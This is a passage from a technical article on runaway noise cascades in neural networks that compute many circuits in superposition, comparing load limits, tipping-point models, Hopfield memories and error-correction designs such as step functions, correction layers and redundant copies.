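The circuits' biases fix the margin, so for a given S and z, T(d/D)² determines how many idle neurons the noise will switch on. In the main network, T(d/D)² was 0.0089, more than twice the limit. With 250 circuits, the same network would have been exactly at the limit, and the bell-curve estimate for one active circuit would put one in 25 idle low-threshold neurons over its threshold at layer 2, compared with one in eight in the main network.

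The room that the limit leaves for superposition depends on the packing, meaning the number of circuit neurons per network neuron, which is Td/D. At the limit, this equals

0.004 × D/d.

Sharing neurons therefore gains nothing until the network is more than 250 times as wide as its circuits. Beyond that point, the gain grows in proportion to the network's width. With circuits of width 4, the gain is tenfold at a network width of 10,000 and a hundredfold at 100,000. If each circuit had 40 neurons per layer instead, a network of width 10,000 would only break even. Linsefors remarked that the networks that would run on a laptop had little room for superposition within the limit.

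The formula also includes z, the number of active circuits, which the limit of 0.004 does not take into account. With three circuits active instead of one, the noise reaches the same level at a third of the load. A network that is safe on ordinary inputs could therefore have a runaway cascade on an input that activates several more circuits than usual, even with no change in its weights.

This is far from the theoretical capacity of about D²/d², which leaves out constants and logarithms. In practice, Linsefors and Bushnaq found it "already pretty hard" to fit about 2D/d circuits, or 500, without the noise blowing up within a few layers. The two results are consistent because the number of circuits still grows with the square of the width when the load is fixed, but the constant in front is 0.004, which cancels the whole advantage at a width of 1,000.

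### Differences from a trained network

The 0.004 limit applies to one task and one way of placing the circuits, in a plain stack of ReLU layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq left out the residual stream for simplicity. Each layer's activations therefore replace those of the layer before, so a neuron that outputs zero erases whatever leaked into it. In a transformer, a leak stays in the residual stream until something removes it, which makes errors harder to contain. Linsefors and Bushnaq expect their results to extend to networks with a residual stream, but only with a different embedding, because this one would not keep the errors contained.

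The network also lacked two operations found in transformers that might reduce noise. A transformer repeatedly rescales its activations, and its attention layers use a function called softmax, which can suppress weak signals in favour of strong ones. Linsefors and Bushnaq mention both possibilities but have not studied either.

The circuits also did not use each other's outputs, and the same circuits were active at every layer. Linsefors regards this as a convenience and expects that in a real network the early computations determine which circuits the later layers use. An on-indicator would then depend on the outputs of other circuits, and an error in one of those outputs could switch on the wrong circuit at full strength, without small leaks having to add up first.

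Nobody trained the network, either, and training might find a better arrangement. In *Challenge*, a July 2026 post about hand-coding networks that memorise facts, the best hand-coded design stored about a tenth as many facts as a trained network of the same shape, when both had to get 90% of them right. That task used random pairs of tokens and a single layer of ReLU neurons, so noise had no later layer in which to build up, and the comparison concerns capacity rather than seizures. If a similar gap exists for circuits that run over several layers, a trained network could take a much higher load than the hand-built one before its idle neurons begin to switch on.

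## Whether the onset is a phase transition

In *Rotations in Superposition*, Linsefors and Bushnaq wrote that "a critical point seems to be reached" as the signal moves deeper into their hand-built network, or as the load or the number of active circuits rises. In physics, a critical point belongs to a phase transition, an abrupt change in the collective behaviour of a large system when a quantity passes a particular value. Linsefors and Bushnaq did not test whether the onset of a seizure is abrupt in this sense.

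The onset may be a phase transition. False activations cause more false activations, and feedback loops of this kind often have two stable states with nothing stable in between. If so, a wide network would work almost perfectly up to a certain load and fail almost completely just beyond it.

In networks of realistic width and depth, performance may instead degrade steeply but smoothly as noise increases. The chance of a false activation follows the tail of a bell curve, so it rises very fast with the noise, and the onset can be steep without a phase transition. In that case there would be some warning, because the number of false activations would climb noticeably before the network's outputs became useless.

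### A minimal model of the loop

A model with one equation is enough to show how the loop could produce an abrupt onset. It is only an illustration and not a published result. Let q be the fraction of silent neurons that are wrongly on in some layer. Every silent neuron has a margin of 1, and the noise reaching it follows a bell curve with variance s + cq. The active circuits supply s, and the false activations supply cq. In the next layer, the fraction wrongly on is

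q′ = Q(1/√(s + cq)),

where Q(x) is the chance that a bell-curve variable with standard deviation 1 exceeds x. With s = 0.05 and c = 10, two slightly different starting values lead to opposite results:

| Layer | Wrongly on, starting at 1.5% | Wrongly on, starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.0007% | 13% |
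| 10 | 0.0004% | 27% |

Three values of q stay the same from one layer to the next. At 0.0004%, the network is quiet, and almost all its noise comes from the active circuits. At 27.5%, the false activations produce enough noise to sustain themselves. Both states are stable, because a small change in q dies away over the next few layers. The third value, 1.75%, is a tipping point, below which q falls back to 0.0004% and above which it climbs to 27.5%.

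The branching ratio explains why. It is the number of new false activations in the next layer that one additional false activation causes. In this model it equals

(c/2) × x³ × φ(x), with x = 1/√(s + cq),

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x. The ratio is 0.008 in the quiet state, so a single stray activation almost never causes another. It is 2.0 at the tipping point, where any excess doubles at each layer. In the noisy state it falls to 0.36, because so many neurons are already on that extra noise makes little difference.

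The ratio passes 1 when only 0.9% of the neurons that should be silent are on, about half the tipping point, but a group of that size still shrinks. This is because the ratio measures the effect of one more false activation, and the earlier ones had much less effect. A runaway in this model therefore needs many false activations at once.

Increasing s, for example by activating more circuits, brings the quiet state and the tipping point closer together. At s = 0.10, the quiet state has 0.18% of the silent neurons on and the tipping point is at 0.54%. At about s = 0.1025, the two meet at 0.33% and disappear. For any larger s, every input eventually reaches the noisy state, with about 28% on, even if it starts with no false activations. With c = 10, the noisy state persists even at s = 0, so an input that had reached it would not recover if its active circuits went silent in later layers.

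The values of s and c were chosen to make the effect easy to see. The model also treats every false activation as equally strong, whereas a ReLU neuron passes on only the amount by which its input exceeds the threshold. Suppose the noise variance in one layer is v, and the variance in the next is s plus c times the average squared excess. A small increase in v then raises the next layer's variance by that increase times c times the fraction of supposedly silent neurons that are on. Symmetric noise can switch on at most half of these neurons. If c is below 2, the increase therefore shrinks at each layer, and the noise settles at a single level that rises smoothly with s, with no tipping point.

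If c is above 2, the tipping point returns, but the network tolerates more noise. With c = 10, the quiet state lasts until s is about 0.37 instead of 0.10. Beyond the tipping point the noise grows without limit, unless something caps the neurons' outputs, as the step function does for the on-indicators in the hand-built network.

In this version, c is the factor by which the noise variance would grow per layer if every neuron passed the noise on. The earlier estimate of that factor, Td/D, is about 2.2 for the main hand-built network. This is barely above 2, although the doubled weights of the on-indicators raise the factor. Whether this network has a tipping point therefore depends on details that neither version of the model captures.

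### How depth and width blur the jump

Even if the tipping point exists, a shallow network may not reveal it. The next table uses the original version of the model with c = 10 and starts each run with no false activations:

| Noise from active circuits (s) | Wrongly on after 5 layers | Wrongly on after very many layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 0.10 | 0.16% | 0.18% |
| 0.11 | 0.45% | 28% |
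| 0.12 | 1.4% | 28% |
| 0.13 | 4.1% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 13% | 28% |
| 0.20 | 24% | 28% |

In a very deep network, the fraction jumps from 0.18% to 28% when s rises from 0.10 to 0.11. Measured after only five layers, it rises gradually as s goes from 0.10 to 0.20. The runaway is slow near the limit because each layer adds only slightly more false activations than the last. At s = 0.11, the fraction doesn't pass 5% until the twelfth layer. The hand-built network performed only five rotations, so both views predict a smooth increase in its errors.

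Width matters because the equation describes averages, while a real layer contains a whole number of neurons. In a layer of 250 silent neurons, the tipping point of 1.75% is between four and five neurons. Suppose the average input switches on 1% of them, or 2.5 neurons. If the neurons misfire independently, about 11% of inputs will switch on five or more and start above the tipping point. With 25,000 silent neurons, 1% is 250 neurons, with a standard deviation of about 16, and the tipping point is at 437, so practically no input would reach it by chance.

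As the load increases, a narrow network would fail on a gradually growing share of its inputs, while a wide one would go from failing on almost none to failing on almost all within a small range of loads. The narrow network's average error would rise smoothly even though its activations either recovered or ran away on each input. The average error is therefore a poor test of whether the onset is a phase transition.

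### Memories that overload

Physicists have solved models in which noise from shared connections causes a sudden collapse. The best known is the Hopfield memory, a network of N neurons that each have a value of +1 or −1 and receive input from all the others. It stores patterns of +1s and −1s in its connections. The weight between two neurons is the product of their values in a pattern, summed over all patterns and divided by N. If the network starts close to a stored pattern, it should settle into that pattern.

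All the patterns share the same connections, so each neuron receives a signal from the pattern being recalled and crosstalk from the rest. Crosstalk plays the same role as interference noise in superposition. If p patterns are stored in N neurons, the load is α = p/N. The crosstalk has variance α when every neuron has the right value, and a larger variance when some neurons have the wrong value.

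Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, analysed the network as N grows with the load fixed. Below a load of about 0.138, the network has a stable state very close to each stored pattern. At that load, 1.5% of the neurons in this state differ from the pattern. Just above it, the equations have no solution that resembles a single stored pattern.

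The feedback is visible in the equations before the collapse. At the critical load, the crosstalk variance is about 1.5 times the 0.138 it would be if no neurons were wrong. A variance of 0.138 would make only 0.36% of neurons wrong, so the feedback multiplies the errors by about four. The memory still works well at that point, so a user who looked only at its accuracy would have little reason to expect a failure.

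For the network to recall a typical stored pattern without any wrong neurons, p has to stay below about N/(2 ln N). In a network of 1,000 neurons that is 72 patterns, compared with 138 if a few errors are acceptable. With a million neurons, the limits are about 36,000 and 138,000. Amit and colleagues used this difference to reconcile earlier estimates that had seemed to contradict each other. Two very different measurements of capacity can both be correct if one is based on when the first error appears and the other on when recall collapses.

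Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1987) compare the noise from stored patterns to temperature in a longer account, *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation*. The comparison fits an overloaded network because heat also disrupts order abruptly in many materials. Their value of 0.138 depends on a simplifying assumption about the symmetry of the solution, and in the 1985 paper they expected the exact value to be slightly higher.

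A Hopfield memory sends its output back to the same neurons again and again, whereas the networks in this subject pass signals forward through layers. Ronny Meir, Eytan Domany and Wolfgang Kinzel studied a layered memory in the late 1980s that is closer to them. Each layer stores its own random version of every pattern, and the connections link a pattern's version in one layer to its version in the next. Let m be the agreement between a layer and the correct pattern, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, and let Δ² be the variance of the crosstalk arriving at the next layer. The solution is a pair of equations that take these values from layer to layer:

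m′ = erf(m/(√2 Δ)) and Δ′² = α + (2/π) exp(−m²/Δ²).

The function erf converts the signal-to-noise ratio into an average agreement. In the second equation, α is the new crosstalk from the other stored patterns, and the last term is the part of the old crosstalk that the neurons pass on. The equations have a solution with good recall up to a load of about 0.269. At that load about 8% of the neurons are wrong, and just above it recall fades completely as the signal passes through more layers.

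This limit is also hard to detect in a network with few layers. At a load of 0.28, which is over the limit, a pattern that starts with no errors has only about 6% of its neurons wrong after five layers, so someone testing a five-layer memory would conclude that it worked.

These results are the best support for the view that overload is a phase transition, because both memories have a loop between errors and crosstalk and both collapse abruptly if the network is large enough. An important difference from networks with inactive circuits is that the neurons in these memories have no silent state. A wrong neuron sends a full-strength signal of the wrong sign, as in the model with equal false activations, whereas a ReLU neuron just past its threshold sends almost nothing. The critical loads of 0.138 and 0.269 patterns per neuron also do not carry over, because the capacity for circuits grows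 with the square of the width.

### Cascades that start from a single unit

Duncan Watts's 2002 paper *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* describes a different way for threshold units to activate one another. Each unit is either off or on and has a few random neighbours. It switches on when the fraction of its neighbours that are on reaches its threshold, and then stays on. Watts was thinking of fashions, collective action and power grid failures.

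If every threshold is 0.18, a unit with five or fewer neighbours switches on as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 0.20. A unit with six neighbours needs two. Large cascades can therefore begin from a single unit only if the easily triggered units form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. For random connections, this happens when the average number of neighbours is between about 1 and 5.8.

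Near the lower end of this range, the network is barely connected, and cascades come in all sizes, with large ones rarer than small ones. Near the upper end, most units have too many neighbours for one alone to activate them. Almost every cascade stops immediately, but a rare one reaches a unit with unusually few neighbours in the right place and then spreads to nearly the whole network. Watts pointed out that this kind of instability is harder to anticipate, because many shocks have little effect before an apparently similar one sets off a huge cascade.

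Noise cascades resemble the upper end. In the hand-built network, a weak false activation changes the reading of a neighbouring circuit by only about 1/36, far less than the margin, so many units have to act together to trigger another. Unlike influence in Watts's model, which only pushes units towards switching on, interference noise has both signs and partly cancels. Watts's condition for a cascade is that each newly switched-on unit triggers more than one other on average. This branching ratio, measured from a single starting unit, would be 0.008 in the minimal model, wrongly suggesting that the network was safe from any seed.

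### Sharp thresholds without a loop

A network without feedback can also have a sharp limit. Li and colleagues proved this in October 2026 for a single layer that stores m features along random directions, with k of them active, and computes the AND of every pair. The width the layer needs depends on what counts as success and on the threshold of each AND.

One criterion requires the expected number of wrong outputs to go to zero as the network grows, and the other requires only that the chance of any wrong output go to zero. The second can be met while the expected number stays large, if errors are rare but come in large groups. A threshold above 1.5, the midpoint between the totals for one feature present and for two, works better than 1.5 itself because far more pairs have one feature present than two.

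When m is much larger than any fixed power of k, the minimum widths are simple multiples of k log m, with natural logarithms. The last column applies the fuller formulas behind these multiples to 20 active features out of a million:

| Criterion | Threshold of the ANDs | Width in units of k log m | Width for k = 20, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors goes to zero | Midpoint | 16 | 5,400 |
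| Chance of any error goes to zero | Midpoint | 8 | 4,700 |
| Expected number of errors goes to zero | Best choice | 4 | 3,400 |
| Chance of any error goes to zero | Best choice | 2 | 3,200 |

The largest multiple is eight times the smallest, but the largest width in this example is only 1.7 times the smallest. The simple multiples leave out terms in log k, which are still large at these sizes.

Errors come in groups because the ANDs share their inputs. With 20 active features out of a million, about 20 million pairs contain one active and one inactive feature, but the layer has only a million separate read-outs. If noise makes one active feature read 1.4 instead of 1, every pair containing it moves much closer to the threshold, and any inactive feature that reads above 0.1 produces a false AND with it. Some inputs can therefore produce very many errors, while most produce none.

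Exact simulations with 1,024 active features show that the expected number of errors can be high even when almost every draw has none. For m = k⁴ and a width 20% above the centre of the transition, 96% of 4,096 random draws had no errors, yet the expected number per draw was 2.3, so the few that failed must have averaged about 50 errors each. In an extreme case with m = k⁶⁴, all 4,096 draws were free of errors, while the expected number was about 3 × 10¹⁹ because of draws too rare for any realistic test to find.

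The minimal model assumes that silent neurons misfire independently, which makes a large initial group of misfiring neurons very unlikely in a wide layer. But if many silent neurons read the same noisy features, an unusual input could switch on enough of them at once to pass the tipping point, even when the average number that misfire is far below it.

The theorems also show how slowly a sharp limit can become sharp. Li and colleagues calculated how much wider than the centre of the transition the layer has to be for 99% of inputs to have no errors, using a nearly optimal threshold and m = k⁴:

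| Active features (k) | Width needed for 99% success, relative to the centre |
|---|---|
| 64 | 2.20 |
| 256 | 1.75 |
| 1,024 | 1.54 |
| 16,384 | 1.35 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.22 |

Only about 15% of inputs succeed at the centre of the transition, so it is a poor guide to a safe width. Even with a million features active at once, the layer must be 22% wider than that to be reliable. For any layer of plausible size, reliability improves gradually with width, although the threshold is sharp in the limit, as the theorem states.

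These results assume random directions and an input chosen independently of them. If someone chooses the active features knowing the directions, the width needed with midpoint thresholds grows as k² log m instead of k log m. Trained directions also do worse than random ones in the worst case, meaning for the least favourable feature and input. For each of their 40 published sets of directions, Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active before a single linear threshold can no longer recover some feature. All 40 reached that limit with 4 to 40 fewer active features than a random set of the same shape. This does not show that trained networks fail earlier in ordinary use.

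These results do not show what happens after the first error in a deep network. For circuits with several layers, Li and colleagues compare the real network with an ideal one that has made no mistakes so far. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability every read-out in the ideal network is correct, so the real network never departs from it and no cascade can begin. This gives a safe width, but the argument does not show whether errors would spread or die out below that width. Li and colleagues leave the sharp limit for circuits with several layers as an open problem.

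### Transitions in width, load and depth

Part of the disagreement arises because the sources vary different quantities. Li and colleagues keep the task fixed and change the width. Amit and colleagues let the network grow while they compare different loads. Linsefors and Bushnaq's remark about a critical point refers partly to depth within a single network, for a single input.

Changing a network's width can produce a transition unrelated to a runaway. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to compress 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of which were active at a time. Narrow networks gave some features directions of normal length and shrank the rest almost to nothing, even though nothing distinguished one feature from another. As the width increased, the share of features with directions of normal length rose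 continuously until it reached 100%. The error fell slowly up to that point, then fell in inverse proportion to the width.

Guo and colleagues call this a continuous phase transition because the share of represented features has a kink at the critical width but no jump. They note that the transition is strictly sharp only in the limit of very large networks. The critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. When some features are more common than others, the network must be wider to represent them all.

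The narrow networks avoided overload by leaving features out instead of storing all of them with too much noise. If training does the same with circuits, a trained network might never reach the load at which a runaway becomes possible, and the sharpness of that limit would not matter in practice. However, the toy model only stores features, and each feature it leaves out adds a fixed amount of error. Whether training would drop a circuit in a deeper network depends on how much that circuit contributes.

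The closest match to the claim about seizures is a transition in load, where the number of circuits, or of active circuits, rises while the network's width and depth stay fixed or grow together. The minimal model has such a transition when the branching ratio can exceed 1 and the network is deep enough. The transition is discontinuous, like the collapse of a Hopfield memory and unlike the kink found by Guo and colleagues. It also differs from the transition between order and chaos in random networks, which concerns small differences between two signals rather than the number of neurons wrongly on.

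The same rule applies at every layer, so a sudden rise in false activations with depth does not imply a critical layer. In the run that started at 2%, false activations rose slowly for three layers and then quickly for several more. A plot of them would seem to show a critical layer only because the growth takes a few layers to become visible. With a slightly larger seed, it would become visible earlier. What Linsefors and Bushnaq saw as the signal moved deeper is therefore compatible with a transition in load but is not evidence for one.

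### A test that could settle it

A single network can't show a phase transition in the strict sense, because the change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Physicists instead check whether the change gets steeper as the system gets larger. Researchers could run the same test on circuits in superposition.

The network would need to grow while the noise each silent neuron receives stayed the same. In the hand-built design, that noise depends on S × z × T(d/D)², so the number of copies S, the number of active circuits z and the load T(d/D)² would all have to stay fixed as the width D increased. A version of the main network with 4,000 neurons per layer instead of 1,000 would then hold about 8,900 circuits instead of 557.

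At each width, the experimenter would vary the load and record the share of inputs that end up activating a large fraction of the neurons that should be silent. If overload is a phase transition, the curves of this share against load should be steeper for wider networks and should all rise near the same load. If overload worsens smoothly, the curves should converge to a single shape with a fixed slope as width increases.

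The networks would also need many more than five layers, and the minimal model shows why. That depth is a problem for rotations, because their arrows accumulate errors even when every threshold holds. Circuits consisting only of an on-indicator would avoid this problem.

A more direct way to look for the tipping point would be to switch on a chosen number of silent neurons in an early layer and follow the activity through later layers. If the network has two stable states, small groups would die out, large ones would set off a runaway cascade, and very few runs would end in between. If it has only one, groups of every size would drift towards the same level of activity. This experiment needs only one network, and it would work even at widths where random variation blurs the average.

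Nobody appears to have published either experiment for circuits in superposition. Linsefors and Bushnaq tried several widths and loads, but they used them to check their error formulas.

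## Ways to stop the runaway and what they cost

A designer can avoid a runaway cascade without knowing whether its onset is a phase transition. The cascade can't start if the noise stays below the thresholds, and since the 1950s people have studied how to keep small errors from growing in unreliable machines. On this view, a runaway cascade is a design fault with known remedies, but most of them use extra neurons, which works against superposition's purpose of saving neurons.

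### Resetting a value at every layer

The hand-built network already contains one remedy, the step function that each circuit applies to its on-indicator:

ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5).

(The formula in *Rotations in Superposition* has the two terms in reverse order, which would give an active circuit an indicator of −1.) The function is flat below 0.25, where both neurons output 0, and above 0.75, where both are active and their outputs differ by exactly 1. Between these values, a reading's distance from 0.5 doubles at each layer until the reading reaches a flat part.

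A single neuron, ReLU(2x − 1), also maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. It blocks more noise in an inactive circuit, up to 0.5 instead of 0.25. But it has no flat part around 1, so an active circuit's error doubles at every layer. An indicator that started at 0.99 would fall to 0 after seven layers and switch its circuit off.

The second neuron prevents this, but it widens each rotation circuit from three neurons to four. The number of circuits that fit is inversely proportional to the square of their width, so the extra neuron reduces capacity by about 44%. Linsefors and Bushnaq admit that using two neurons to copy one yes-or-no value may seem silly. They suggest thinking of the step function as a stand-in for more complicated logic that decides which circuits run.

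A steeper step would tolerate more noise. A slope of 3 instead of 2 would remove errors of up to 1/3. In the main network with one active circuit, the share of idle low-threshold neurons that switch on at layer 2 would fall from one in eight to one in fifteen, by the earlier bell-curve estimate. But any noise that got past the threshold would be tripled instead of doubled. No slope can raise the tolerance above 0.5, because a reading of 0.5 is equally far from both correct values.

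### How many copies fit

Using several copies of each circuit neuron also helps, because it weakens each leak. The hand-built network uses six. With z active circuits and S copies, an inactive circuit's indicator reads z/S in the worst case. Keeping that at or below 0.25 takes at least 4z copies, or 12 for three active circuits.

The main network cannot fit 12 copies of each of its 557 circuits. Two circuits may share at most one neuron per group, so no two of them can use the same pair of neurons. A group of 250 neurons contains 31,125 pairs, and a circuit with 12 copies uses 66 of them, so at most 471 circuits fit. For 557 circuits, the limit is 11 copies each. The placement method based on prime factors allows only six, because it soon runs out of spacings that fit. Linsefors expects this to matter less in wider networks.

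Linsefors also thinks more copies would be better in general, because the noise would consist of more and smaller contributions. More copies do weaken the worst leaks, but each one occupies a neuron that other circuits are using, and the squared noise at a neuron, S × z × T(d/D)², grows with the number of copies S. By the same bell-curve estimate, going from six copies to 11 raises the share of idle low-threshold neurons over their threshold from one in eight to about one in five. Averaging over the extra copies doesn't make up for this increase. More copies reduce the typical noise only if the network also becomes wider or holds fewer circuits.

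Alex Gibson suggested giving each circuit more indicator neurons instead. For wide circuits, the loss of capacity is fairly small: making every circuit 10% wider reduces capacity by about 17%. Adding a second pair of indicator neurons to each rotation circuit would widen it from four neurons to six and reduce capacity by 56%, and Gibson agreed that the idea makes little sense for circuits this small. Linsefors thought that using more of the network for indicators and less for arrows might be an improvement, but did not expect it to make the contributions to the noise any more independent.

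### Layers that only correct errors

Hänni and colleagues use whole layers to reduce errors. Their networks carry out logical computations in many steps, with many gates, such as ANDs, at each step. After every layer of gates, they insert a layer that re-encodes all the yes-or-no features with less error but computes nothing new.

Suppose k of m features are active in a layer with d dimensions. The correction layer assigns each feature about √(d/k) random positions, with a random sign at each. It reads every feature, writes each active feature's signs (+1 or −1) at its positions, and rounds the total at each position to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The rounding function is a staircase of four steps with slope 3. It removes any error below 1/3 and takes eight ReLU neurons per position.

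Rounding can fail in two ways. Three or more active features may meet at one position and push its total past 2, but this is rare when few features are active. The noise at a position may also exceed 1/3. Each position collects the reading errors of about m/√(dk) features, and their squares add because the signs are random. If each reading has the usual error of √(k/d), the squared noise at a position is

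(m/√(dk)) × (k/d) = m√k/d^1.5.

For the rounding to work, this has to stay well below 1/9. With k fixed, m can therefore grow only as fast as d^1.5.

For example, with d = 10,000, m = 20,000 and k = 4, each feature has 50 positions and 100 features share each position. A reading error of 0.02 produces noise of about 0.2 at a position, and rounding removes it completely at nine positions in ten. A reading error of 0.05 produces noise of 0.5, and about half the positions are wrong after rounding. The correction layer therefore has its own error threshold and has to act before errors exceed it.

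Hänni and colleagues prove that a network of width d and depth 2L can carry out L steps with about d^1.5 gates each, ignoring logarithmic factors. The construction works on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs, and L can be any polynomial in the number of gates. Half the layers only correct errors, and the required width grows with the square of the number of active features. At a width of 10,000, d^1.5 is a million, compared with a hundred million for designs that approach d².

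Rounding requires a list of allowed values, and Hänni and colleagues consider only features that are present or absent. Linsefors and Bushnaq point out that rounding a rotation circuit's arrow would require restricting it to certain angles. With eight allowed directions, the tips of neighbouring arrows are 0.77 apart, so rounding could remove errors of up to 0.38, but with 36 directions that limit falls to 0.087. Each circuit would also have to rotate its arrow by a whole number of these steps.

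Linsefors and Bushnaq think more active correction might keep their network working for many more layers, but doubt it would let them fit in many more circuits. This is plausible, because correction stops errors from adding up across layers, while the noise that arises within a single layer depends on the load.

Adler and Shavit make every intermediate result exact, so no correction is needed. When each input feature affects only a few outputs, their design sends it through channels assigned to those outputs, though the channels share neurons. This works as long as no feature affects more outputs than the fourth root of the total, which is about 31 for a million outputs. Features that affect more outputs need different techniques, which makes the full design fairly complicated.

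### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In lectures at Caltech in 1952, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could be reliable if all its parts sometimes fail, including those that correct errors. He concluded that it could if the parts fail rarely enough, and published the result in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). One of his methods replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same value, and repairs the bundle by majority votes among its wires.

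A simple calculation shows how the votes work. Suppose a fraction q of the wires in a large bundle is wrong. Each voter takes three of them at random and outputs the majority value, but gives the wrong output with probability p. After one round, the fraction wrong is

q′ = p + (1 − 2p)(3q² − 2q³).

If p is 1% and 10% of the wires start out wrong, the next three rounds of voting leave 3.7%, 1.4% and 1.1% wrong. The fraction never reaches zero, because the voters keep adding errors. If p is above 1/6, repeated votes bring the fraction to 50%, where the bundle carries no information. This agrees with the known result that formulas built from noisy three-input gates can compute reliably at any failure rate below 1/6.

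Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, because it required better neurons than one could expect in real brains. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different code. Repetition is effective against parts that either work or fail, because the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. N copies reduce small random errors in a neuron's output only by a factor of √N, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 copies.

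Zlokapa and colleagues based their code on grid cells, which are brain cells that help represent an animal's location. The code stores a number as its position in several repeating cycles. With cycles of length 3, 5 and 7, the number 52 is 1/3 of the way through the first, 2/5 through the second and 3/7 through the third. The number 53 is at 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7, which is clearly different in every cycle. A decoder compares the noisy positions with those of every allowed number and picks the best match. If the allowed numbers are only a small part of the 105 that the cycles can distinguish, noise seldom makes a wrong number fit best.

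Zlokapa and colleagues proved that noisy neurons alone can evaluate a logical formula of N gates with an error of at most ε, using on the order of N log(N/ε) neurons, if the noise in the neurons' outputs and the failure rate of their connections are both below fixed thresholds. The number of cycles needed grows exponentially with the variance of the noise, and grid cells have only about ten, but the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 copies of each. With ten cycles and 3,000 copies, the estimated thresholds were a standard deviation of 1.4 for the noise and a 70% failure rate for connections. They estimated that real neurons have a noise standard deviation of about 0.5 and a connection failure rate of about 50%.

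Copying neurons can also increase their margins directly. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) studies threshold units whose noise-free totals are whole numbers, which gives each unit a margin of 1/2. Making r copies of every unit and connecting each copy to all the copies of its inputs raises the margin to r/2, but multiplies the number of connections by r². Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, a network that prints a description of itself failed after 143 bytes. With three copies of every unit, it printed the whole description even when the standard deviation was 0.25.

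These copies protect less well against false outputs. When outputs flip at random, Norton's guarantee holds only if the flip rate is below a limit, which is lower for units with more inputs. Some units in the network had 256 inputs, which put the limit at 0.07%. At flip rates above 0.2%, adding copies makes such a unit almost certain to fail when all its inputs should be 0. Splitting these units into ones with at most eight inputs would raise the limit to 2.3%, but would increase the layers needed for each computation step from 13 to 17.

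All three results assume that parts fail independently and at a fixed rate, so adding a copy doesn't make the others less reliable. In superposition at a fixed width, extra copies share neurons with other circuits and add noise to those circuits, and each false activation adds more. Norton also notes that multiplying the weights by r gives the same margin without any copies, but here that would amplify the interference too, because it arrives through the same weights. The theorems show that noisy neurons can compute reliably, but not that they can do so in a network with no neurons to spare.

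### Silencing every block but one

In Gibson's ping-pong design, the signal passes back and forth between a circuit's own pair of blocks, and silent neurons stay so far below their thresholds that noise can't start a runaway. The input comes with a code for each of the two blocks, i and j. When the signal moves from i to j, the code for j puts a very large negative bias on every block except j, while the code for i supplies the circuit's own biases. Only this circuit uses the weights from i to j at this step.

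The design needs a width of

D + D/d + log₂(D/d),

where D/d is the number of blocks and the logarithm is rounded up. For D = 1,000 and d = 4, the code for the sending block takes 250 neurons, one for each block. The code for the receiving block takes only eight, because a binary address is enough to silence the others: each block receives a large negative bias for every digit that differs from its own address. Two extra layers move the input into its first block and the output out of the last one. By a simple count of weights and biases, a network of this size could hold at most about 111,000 five-layer circuits, so the design's 62,500 circuits are 56% of that limit.

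The design works for only one active circuit at a time. Suppose one active circuit uses blocks i and j and another uses k and l. Blocks j and l would both have to stay on, but the network also contains weights from i to l and from k to j, which belong to two other circuits. Blocks j and l would therefore each receive a second full-strength signal through the wrong weights. Gibson has looked for a version that handles z active circuits with z times as many parameters and no extra layers, and thinks even that increase would be hard to avoid.

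The input also has to include the address of the right circuit, which takes about 16 bits when there are 62,500 circuits. In a trained network, earlier layers would have to compute this address and could get it wrong. The design stops noise from switching on extra circuits but doesn't help the network choose the right one.

Gibson distrusts any noise in the intermediate layers because neural networks have very large Lipschitz constants. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference between two inputs. The usual bound multiplies the layers' factors together, so a factor of 2 per layer allows a small error to grow a millionfold over 20 layers. A guarantee based on such a bound might require an impractically large network. Gibson therefore prefers designs that are exactly right with high probability and fail completely otherwise.

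This is a good reason to doubt the guarantees, but a weaker reason to reject the noisy designs themselves. The step function has a Lipschitz constant of 2 because it can double a difference, but it also removes any error below 0.25. The bound depends only on the function's steep middle, so it doesn't reflect the flat ends, where those errors are removed.

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes a toy model that learned a solution of the kind Gibson prefers. The model gives each token a binary code and behaves like a Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set. An ordinary Bloom filter never misses an item in the set but occasionally accepts one that isn't. The toy model outputs the right set of tokens with high probability, although its mechanism is only partly understood.

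### Deciding early which circuits can run

Gibson also proposed having the network record which circuits are active in an early layer, before much noise has built up, and carry that record through the later layers. In the comments on *Rotations in Superposition*, Gibson suggested adding T neurons for this, one per circuit, which would mean 557 more in a network of 1,000 neurons. Linsefors objected that a network in superposition has no spare neurons.

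However, the record could itself be in superposition. Linsefors agreed that if the same circuits stay active throughout, as they do in the rotation network, the designer can store the correct indicators at the start and copy them from layer to layer. The indicators could then no longer take part in a seizure. If 200 neurons held all 557 indicators along random directions, the read-out noise with three active circuits would be about √(3/200), or 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, about one input in 80 would wrongly switch on an inactive circuit. This rate would be the same at any depth if the copying added no noise.

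Linsefors and Bushnaq chose not to do this because they wanted to test a method that would also work when the set of active circuits changes, as Linsefors expects it to in a real network. At the start, a transformer has little more than the current token and its position, and every later step adds some noise if the network uses superposition.

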